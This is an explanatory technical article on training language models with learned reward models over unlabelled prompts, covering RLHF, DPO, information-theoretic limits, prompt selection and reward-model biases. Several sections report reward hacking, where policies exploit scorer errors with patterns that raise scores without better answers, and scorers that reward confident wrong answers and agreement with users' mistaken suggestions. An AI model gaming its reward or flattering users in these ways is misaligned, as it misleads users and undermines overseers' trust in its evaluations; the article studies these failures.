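# Training language models on unlabelled prompts with a learned scorer, and how they drift without new human feedback

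## The training loop: human labels, a scorer and prompts without labels

Training on unlabelled prompts with a learned scorer is a way to improve a language model's answers without asking people to judge each one. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, but this alone does not make its answers useful or true, so developers train it further on human judgments of its answers. Because these judgments cost money, developers collect a limited number, train a second model to predict them, and use that model to score answers to prompts that have no human judgments. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward.

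*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early system of this kind, with the help of 40 contractors. The training data included human-written example answers for about 13,000 prompts and human rankings of model answers for about 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, all from users of OpenAI's service, with no human labels.

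Without new human judgments, nothing in this loop corrects the scorer's mistakes. The model can then drift, meaning that it moves away from what people would judge good, while its scores keep rising. A scorer that is still being trained can drift in the same way.

### The parts

The policy is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples answers according to those probabilities. A scorer is anything that scores an answer, or picks the better of two, in place of a person. The most common scorer is a reward model, usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer.

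Reward models learn from preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person, or sometimes an AI system, judged better. Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to put consistent, fine-grained numbers on single answers, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. An unlabelled prompt comes with no human judgment of any answer and no reference answer to check against. A round is one pass of generating answers, scoring them and updating the policy, the scorer or both.

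### One prompt, four answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for advice before a first date at the beach. Suppose this post is an unlabelled prompt. The policy writes four summaries of it, and the reward model gives them scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4 (invented for this example).

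Training can use these scores in two ways, without a person reading any of the four summaries. It can keep only the summaries that scored 2.1 and −0.4 and store them as a pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as the winner. That mark is called a pseudo-label because it comes from the scorer, though training treats it like a person's label. Or training can use all four scores as rewards. The average is 0.8, so an update makes the summaries at 2.1 and 1.2 more likely and the other two less likely, each in proportion to its distance from the average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, does this after dividing the distances by the spread of the scores. The older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead compares each answer's score with a score predicted by a learned model.

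### From comparisons to scores

People often disagree about close cases. In the four-way comparisons of Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers themselves chose the same answer only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random picks. A reward model therefore has to predict how likely a person is to prefer an answer, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$,

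$$p(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The best and worst beach summaries are 2.5 points apart, which gives 92%.

To train the reward model, developers adjust it until the recorded human choices become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, the loss to minimise is

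$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the labelled comparisons. If a labeller did prefer the summary that scored 2.1, the pair adds only 0.08 to the loss. If the labeller chose the other one, it adds 2.58, and training pulls the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

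The formula uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the result, so an answer to a Reddit post and an answer to a coding question may differ in quality even if both score 2.1.

### Maximising the score, minus a penalty

The policy then trains to earn high scores. Left unchecked, it would settle on whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, including text unlike anything in the human comparisons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In words, the policy should maximise its average score minus a constant times its distance from where it began:

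$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second formula defines the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting model's, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms). If training has made a summary twenty times more likely than under the starting model, that summary contributes $\log 20$, or about 3 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.3, which reduces the summary's score of 2.1 to an effective 1.8.

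According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty slows over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still means better answers, but it does not make the scores more accurate.

Mathematically the objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$:

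$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 2.5 points multiplies the odds of the best beach summary over the worst by about 12. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 70 billion. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the formula shows how strongly a weak penalty can amplify a scoring error.

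The objective averages the reward model's scores over prompts and the policy's own answers. This requires no labels, so training can use any prompt.

### Dropping the reward model, and the question that followed

This is why early RLHF routinely used unlabelled prompts. For a task that required text in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning over two million sampled continuations, or 400 scored continuations per comparison.

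Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins from the exact solution above and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is awkward to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains goes into the reward-model loss in place of $r$:

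$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This objective raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, relative to the starting model, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. The implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the same expression used as the penalty in the previous objective. Anyone with both models can compute it for any answer.

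DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, but its loss averages only over labelled pairs. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compare the data the two methods use. Both need preference labels, but PPO also uses a set of unlabelled prompts, which the policy answers during training. DPO in its basic form cannot use such prompts.

Rafailov and colleagues tested two policies trained to summarise Reddit posts, one with DPO and one with PPO, on news articles. GPT-4, used in place of human raters, picked the DPO summary over the reference summary 36% of the time and the PPO summary 26% of the time, although only PPO had used additional unlabelled Reddit prompts. The test is weak evidence about the value of those prompts, because the two policies also differed in training algorithm. The researchers left open whether a DPO policy could make similarly good use of unlabelled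 prompts by labelling its own answers.

### What happens to the scorer between rounds

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort training methods into levels by how much of the process still needs people. At the lowest level, a person supplies the judgment or the answer for each training example. At the second, a reusable scorer applies recorded human standards to any number of answers. At higher levels, rewards come from sources such as the model's own confidence, agreement among its answers, or the result of running a program. RLHF occupies the two lowest levels, and scorers that train themselves are on the border of the third.

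The ladder classifies where the standard comes from. Drift depends just as much on what happens to the scorer during training, and there are four arrangements for this.

**The scorer stays frozen.** *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from Amazon. The last of its eight training stages uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. Training ignores the human verdicts, and an openly available reward model provides every reward, with a deduction for overlong answers. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on the benchmark's creative-writing part. A language model also judges that benchmark, so the figures measure agreement with a second automatic grader, not with people. Chang and colleagues put this stage last because they considered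 its reward the most vulnerable to gaming, and a late start gives the policy less time to exploit it. Human preferences enter such a loop only through the labels used to train the reward model. The prompts added afterwards contain information about what users ask for, but not about which answers are good.

**The scorer trains again on fresh human labels.** People judge answers from the current policy, which gives the scorer new information about the kinds of answers the policy now tends to write. In one version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. Labellers preferred the resulting policy's Reddit summaries 71% of the time to those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on labels of the original model's output. Retraining made no difference on the style tasks, perhaps because those tasks need so few labels.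 According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also gathered new preference labels on its latest chat model before each round of training, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answers that were not in its training data.

**The scorer trains again on its own labels.** In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), a reward model labels pairs of answers that no person has compared, then trains on the pairs it labelled with high confidence. This filter is essential, because training on all its labels would reproduce the same model. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) combines a few labelled pairs with a large pool of single answers, and uses a score threshold to sort those answers into good and bad. With 1% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the method beat strong alternatives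 that had 10%.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update the reward model continuously during policy training. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of answers, and a small added component predicts their average score. Answers that score well above the prediction become positive examples, those well below it become negative examples, and training discards the rest. The reward model learns to score the two groups further apart, then rescores the same answers for the policy update. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.3%, with no new human labels and no outside judge. As with a frozen scorer, the only new outside data are prompts. One weakness is that an answer scored too high by mistake is treated as a positive example.

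**The policy is its own scorer.** *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) presents a method that runs DPO on a small labelled seed set and then has the policy label its own new answers in repeated rounds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, sample 16 answers per prompt from a DPO-trained policy, rank them by implicit reward with a deduction for length, and run DPO again on the best and worst. Two rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate of a model based on Llama 3 from 18.2% to 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. A policy can also grade its own answers in words, as in self-rewarding training.

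When one model is both policy and scorer, updating the policy also changes the scorer, and the loop has no independent record of human preferences unless developers add one. Chen and colleagues did so by mixing the original preference labels into each round's data; with one of their two base models, an even mix of old labels and new pseudo-labels worked best. Those original labels came from UltraFeedback, which Ivison and colleagues class as synthetic, so the human contribution was already indirect. The prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so the experiment answers only half of the question that Rafailov and colleagues asked. It shows that a DPO policy can label its own answers well enough to improve on them for a round or two, but because every prompt in the experiment had been part of the labelled data, we can't tell whether prompts from outside that data would have added anything.

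## What unlabelled prompts can add when no new labels arrive

A reward model's information about human preferences comes only from its labels and the language model it started as. Scoring new answers adds no more information, so training on those scores should do no better than training the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does.

Training on unlabelled prompts with a learned scorer often works better than training on the labels directly. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO and DPO the same labels and the same prompts from five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO gave much stronger results when developers repeated it on response pairs from the updated policy. So generating and scoring new responses can improve a model without new information about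 people's preferences, and the value of unlabelled prompts depends on how it does this.

### The data-processing inequality

The formal version of the puzzle is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality: no computation on data can increase the information they hold about their source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training loops. Let $X$ be what the model should learn (here, what people prefer), $D$ the labels and $Z$ the trained model. If training has no access to $X$ except through $D$, then

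$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The proof counts the information that the labels and the model jointly hold about $X$ in two ways. Starting from the labels, the total is what they hold plus whatever the model adds for someone who already has them, which is nothing. Starting from the model, the total is what it holds plus whatever the labels still add, which cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so the model cannot hold more than the labels. Random sampling does not get around it, since random numbers contain nothing about human preferences.

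When a model trains only on its own output, the same argument applies to every round, so information about $X$ can never increase. For example, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier verdicts, with no fixed criteria, and it accepted fewer and fewer of the same answers until it rejected nearly all of them. A reward based on the policy's own confidence also cannot add information about $X$.

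An outside signal $S$, such as a program that tests code, raises the ceiling to $I(X;D) + I(X;S\mid D)$. Li and colleagues count frozen judges as outside signals too, but for a frozen reward model this depends on the comparison. Relative to the labels that trained it, the reward model adds nothing. Relative to the policy in round $t$, it may add a good deal:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t).$$

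The last term stays positive as long as the reward model has learned something from the labels that the policy has not. Training on unlabelled prompts can transfer this information to the policy. It can add information beyond the labels only if the reward model was built from a different or larger language model whose pretraining gave it information about good answers that the policy lacks.

The inequality also ignores the computation needed to use information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without human games to learn from. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules of a game already determine the best moves. But a learner with limited computing power can't work out those moves from the rules, so computation can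 produce data that teach it something. How much it can learn depends on the computation that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues had language models predict the outcome of simple rules applied 48 times to a row of cells. One rule gave patterns that the models learned almost at once, another gave output they could not learn to predict, and a third gave complex patterns that they kept learning from.

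The rules of chess define a win exactly, but a reward model only approximates what people like, so more computation also brings out the consequences of its mistakes.

### Why the detour through a reward model should change nothing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning on a reward model reaches the same policy as DPO. The paper distinguishes global reward models, the usual kind, which score the whole answer at once, from local ones, which add up the log-probabilities that a policy assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. DPO's implicit reward is a local reward measured relative to the starting model.

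The theorem assumes that the global and local reward models can represent the same set of scoring functions, that both stages of training reach their exact optimum, and that the policy can represent the result. The argument is then short. Both methods fit the same comparisons with the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. With $\beta = 1$ it is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

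Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under this reward. The exact solution from the previous section gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)\big) = \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x).$$

The result holds for any number of labels, however well they cover the possible answers. Extra prompts would not change it, because the DPO policy is already optimal for each of them.

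### Testing the explanations on one task

To see how real training compares, Swamy and colleagues then trained language models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO with the same settings throughout, because earlier comparisons had mostly set DPO against PPO, which mixes the effect of the data with that of the algorithm.

The offline runs trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. The online runs used the same posts but new summaries. For each post, the policy wrote 25 summaries, a global reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a training pair. Both kinds of run started from the same model and took the same number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly the same when the researchers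 used only a fraction of the labels. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO on those labels.

These gains required no unlabelled prompts, only new answers to old ones. Swamy and colleagues went through the possible reasons.

One possible explanation for online training's advantage over offline training is that answers from the current policy are valuable in themselves. But their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so it is unclear how they could teach anything new. Another is that offline training is worse at keeping the policy near its starting model, but the advantage appeared even though both kinds of run used the same penalty. A third is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. However, online training still improved the DPO policy in a test with a narrow dataset, in which every summary came from the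 starting policy and GPT-4o picked the winners.

Extra data might also make optimisation easier even if it is logically redundant. A sudoku is easier to solve with more squares filled in, although the original squares already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts. They took the posts from an earlier stage of training, had the policy summarise them and used the reward model to rank the summaries. This nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.

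This is the most direct test of whether more unlabelled prompts help, but it is narrow. The added posts were of the same kind as the old ones, and the starting policy had already trained on human-written summaries of them, so the result is weak evidence about prompts from a new domain.

The last of these explanations was that reward models cope better than policies with unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers trained from the same starting point on the same comparisons: a global reward model, a local one, and DPO's implicit reward. The global model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and the implicit reward the least. The scorers ranked in the same order when each picked the best of many new summaries. Other researchers have also found that implicit rewards generalise less well, but here the difference already appeared on familiar data, so unfamiliar answers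 cannot be its root cause.

### A scorer can be simpler than the policy it trains

The remaining explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. A finished sudoku, for example, is much quicker to check than to solve. Similarly, the rule that separates good summaries from bad ones may be fairly simple, while a policy that writes good summaries has to get dozens of word choices right in a row.

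Swamy and colleagues suggest that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. When the scorer is simpler than the policy, a limited set of labels may therefore be enough to learn a good scorer but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning uses the scorer to train a policy, so it only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple scorer, whereas DPO uses the same labels to search among all policies.

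DPO also learns a scorer, but a more complicated one. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and to set the right probability for each token, the policy must account for every way the answer could continue. A global reward model only has to score the finished text. Each can be converted into the other mathematically, but converting the global reward into the policy takes reinforcement learning.

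If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. With two-word summaries, online training added at most about one percentage point. In the other task, they measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect scorer would have to memorise the references, and a policy that had memorised them could copy them. Online training brought no gain there, although a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

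Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out alternatives. The reward model in the ROUGE-L test never saw the references while scoring, so there may have been no gain simply because it scored badly. Two-word summaries leave little room for 25 attempts to differ. A separate finding supports the explanation better. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is a simple task. All of this evidence comes from one task and fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to refute the hypothesis.

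On this account, the scorer has already learned a rule from the labels, and unlabelled prompts help train the policy to follow it. Once the policy has trained on enough Reddit posts, more of them add little.

### Prompts aimed at a particular test

Training on new kinds of prompt can help, as Ivison and colleagues found in 2024. Their policy, the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2, initially solved 46% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. They trained it with PPO on questions from the benchmark's training set, using a reward model's scores and no reference answers. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose to 62%.

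Only part of this gain comes from the choice of prompts. With general prompts from UltraFeedback, a reward model of the same size trained on UltraFeedback alone brought accuracy to 58.0%, and one trained on a mixture of datasets brought it to 51.5%. The matched prompts therefore added between 4 and 11 points. The 70-billion-parameter scorer may also be better at mathematics than the 13-billion-parameter policy, in which case some of the gain came from the scorer's pretraining rather than from the labels.

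New prompts did not help as much with smaller reward models. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with either set of mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. Even the larger model trained on UltraFeedback did poorly on mathematics questions collected from other datasets. Ivison and colleagues suspect that reward models generalise poorly to prompts unlike those in their training data.

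They also tried to improve the policy across the board by mixing mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback while keeping the total at about 61,000. The average fell slightly with all four reward models:

| Reward model | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, mixed prompts | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
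| 13B, trained on a data mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| 70B, trained on a data mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

Adding the new prompts without removing any old ones did not help either. With a policy based on Llama 3, the mixed prompts lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough for general training. That might explain why the scores did not improve, but it does not explain why reasoning fell by 20 points.

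### When more prompts help

These experiments suggest four conditions for unlabelled prompts to help. The scorer must have learned something that the policy has not. It must rank answers to the new prompts correctly. The policy's answers to the same prompt must differ in quality, because otherwise the scorer has nothing to rank. And the new prompts must require skills that the existing prompts don't cover. Work from the past two years, mostly on larger or newer models, lets us check these conditions.

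*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares prompt sets for GRPO with a learned reward. Prompts from real conversations with chatbots worked better than both UltraFeedback, whose prompts were relatively simple, and a broad mixture with many mathematics questions and attempts to get around safety rules. This result fits the condition about unpractised skills, because the goal was better conversation. A weaker reward model lowered results on tests other than chat.

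GRPO needs answers of different quality because it compares each answer's score with the average for that prompt. If all four summaries of the beach post scored 1.2, each would equal the average and the update would be zero. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this fact. Before each pass through the data, a second language model, the tutor, compares two of the policy's answers to every prompt. If it finds no difference in quality, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria for the judge. One prompt was for a friendly email to an employee whose daughter had been ill, with a reminder about doctor's notes. Every answer scored 100 until the tutor added a requirement to name the company policy, after which the scores spread out.

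A prompt can lose its value as the policy improves. When Kim and colleagues tried policies of different sizes, the share of prompts that needed a harder version rose from 8% for the smallest policy to 41% for the largest. This is a reason to keep adding prompts even when no new labels arrive.

The benefit was modest, however. The policy averaged 49.1 on three instruction-following benchmarks before training, 50.5 after training on fixed prompts and 52.0 after training with the tutor. Making all the prompts harder in advance, without regard to the policy, gave 50.2. Adding requirements to a random 28% of prompts achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on the benchmarks' main scores, so careful selection was not the main source of the gain. A spread of scores can also mislead. One answer to the email prompt contained only the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]", and Kim and colleagues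 present it as meeting the new requirement.

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces eva, a method that uses the spread of scores to create new prompts. For each prompt, eva measures how far the best answer scores above the average one or, when used with DPO, above the worst. For the beach post, these gaps are 1.3 and 2.5 points. Eva is more likely to choose prompts with large gaps, and a language model writes variations on them. A fixed reward model scores all the answers. With DPO, eva raised Gemma 2 9B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 51.6% to 60.1%. With an online algorithm, it did about as well as ordinary training on six times as many human prompts.

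That is a far larger effect than Swamy and colleagues got from tripling their Reddit posts. Arena-Hard covers 250 topics, so a policy has much more room to improve, and eva concentrates on prompts where the policy's answers still vary. But the method assumes the reward model is correct. A mistaken score can also produce a large gap between answers, and eva would then generate more prompts like the one that was scored wrongly.

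The scorer needs to tell apart answers to the same prompt, and a good overall record does not guarantee that it can. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains that a judge can agree well with a reference across a whole dataset because it recognises which prompts tend to get good answers, while hardly distinguishing between the answers to each prompt. The study did not train a policy, but GRPO and DPO learn only from differences within a prompt, so such a judge would give them little to learn from.

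The largest test of adding prompts failed because of the scorer. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million prompts to an existing one million and saw no improvement in policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Their scorer compared each answer with a reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known solution, and for everything else, it was the best of several earlier answers, as picked by a reward model. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answers scored above the reference. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. The worst cases had the highest scores.

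They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the five million new prompts, and the larger policy's average on a difficult in-house test rose from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on these half a million prompts worked better than training on all five million. In a trial with the smaller policy, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

Selection can also matter more than quantity on tasks with checkable answers. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports that well-chosen subsets match training on the full pool. But in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), hard prompts brought the smallest gains and prompts of medium difficulty the largest. The best prompts probably differ from those for a learned scorer because a low score can mean something different in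 each case. When a program checks the answers, a low score means that the policy keeps failing and has few successes to learn from. With a learned scorer, it can also mean that the policy has not yet learned to exploit the scorer's errors.

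## Scorers trained on human comparisons and what they respond to

The errors that a policy can exploit begin in the reward model's training. The loss falls when the reward model correctly predicts which of two answers a person picked, regardless of which features it uses to predict. If a feature is more common in the picked answers, the model can lower its loss by scoring answers with that feature higher, even if people picked them for other reasons.

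*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which combines several public preference datasets. When only one of the two answers contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only lists would minimize its loss on these pairs by giving lists a fixed bonus of about 0.64 points (the $b$ for which $\sigma(b) = 0.655$), which would cut the loss by about 7%.

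Some of the lists presumably made an answer easier to read, while others happened to be in answers that won for their content. The scorer gives the same bonus to both kinds, and to pointless lists too. Training a policy magnifies the effect. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies by about 600 the odds of an answer with a list over an equally good answer without one.

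Real reward models respond to many features besides lists. To measure how much one feature contributes to the score, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in that feature and little else.

### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so side effects of rewriting could not be mistaken for effects of the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork data.

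The reward models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of comparisons and contradicted the human majority vote on only about 15% of these pairs. On short general questions, the bonus for lists therefore reflects what people like. The models did much worse on technical jargon and on vague answers that touch on many points without saying anything specific, contradicting the majority on more than half of the pairs for each feature. Across all the features tested, people's choices had a slight negative correlation with the added feature (−0.12), while the reward model's choices had a clear positive one (+0.36).

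Rewritten answers may not resemble those models normally produce. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test that uses natural answers instead. The test keeps only pairs in which the answer that clearly lost the human vote is at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and has at least as much formatting. A scorer that relies on length or formatting gets these pairs wrong.

The effect of length is easier to isolate in mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer and stay correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collected three solutions to each of many GSM8K problems: an incorrect one (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a padded version of the correct one (477). If length had no effect, padding the correct solution would not change how often a reward model scored it above the incorrect one.

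All five reward models in the study failed this test, but in different ways. The oldest did no better than chance on solutions of normal length, but usually scored the correct solution higher once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the advantage of long answers, were more likely to score an incorrect solution above the correct one when the correct one was padded.

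According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting for length can redirect the policy towards other features that raise the score, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. The paper also cites an experiment in which two correction methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

To test the effect of confidence, Fein and colleagues changed only how each answer began. One version stated the answer directly, and the other started with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five reward models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

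To measure agreement with the user, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message. They used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so any change was due to the suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

Fein and colleagues partly removed the effects of length and hedging on a reward model's scores without retraining the model. Before a reward model scores an answer, it converts the answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers averaged the representations of hedged answers and of direct answers separately, took the difference between the two averages, and removed the component along that difference from every representation. This reduced the penalty for hedging and left accuracy on a general benchmark almost unchanged.

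The same method did not work for agreement, because agreeing with users is often right. One reward model sided with 99.6% of users who suggested the correct answer and with 58% of those who suggested a wrong one. Deleting the component that represents agreement reduced both rates.

### One number for the whole answer

These tests all concern the standard reward model, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call explicit to distinguish it from DPO's implicit reward. It reads the prompt and the finished answer, compresses them into one representation $h_{x,y}$, and computes the score as a weighted sum of its entries:

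$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle,$$

where $u$ is the list of weights. Scoring takes one pass through the model, which makes this the cheapest kind of scorer to run once it has been trained, though developers must train and store it separately from the policy.

The formula also shows how the model generalises. Suppose only the weights $u$ change in training. After one step on a labelled pair, the score of some new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

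$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle.$$

The score rises if the new answer's representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so what the model learns from one answer can carry over to a paraphrase that shares none of its words.

A scorer's accuracy carries over less well to new subjects. Explicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics were about 97% accurate on new mathematics pairs but only 50.5% accurate on chat and code, where guessing gives 50%. In a 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that many reward models of this kind become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes.

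### The implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy

DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, comes from solving the penalised objective for the score. Because a policy writes an answer one token at a time, the logarithm splits into a sum over the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;=\; \beta\sum_k \log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

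Here $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th. Each token contributes to the score according to how much more likely it has become since training began. There is no extra model to train, but scoring an answer requires a pass through both the policy and its starting model.

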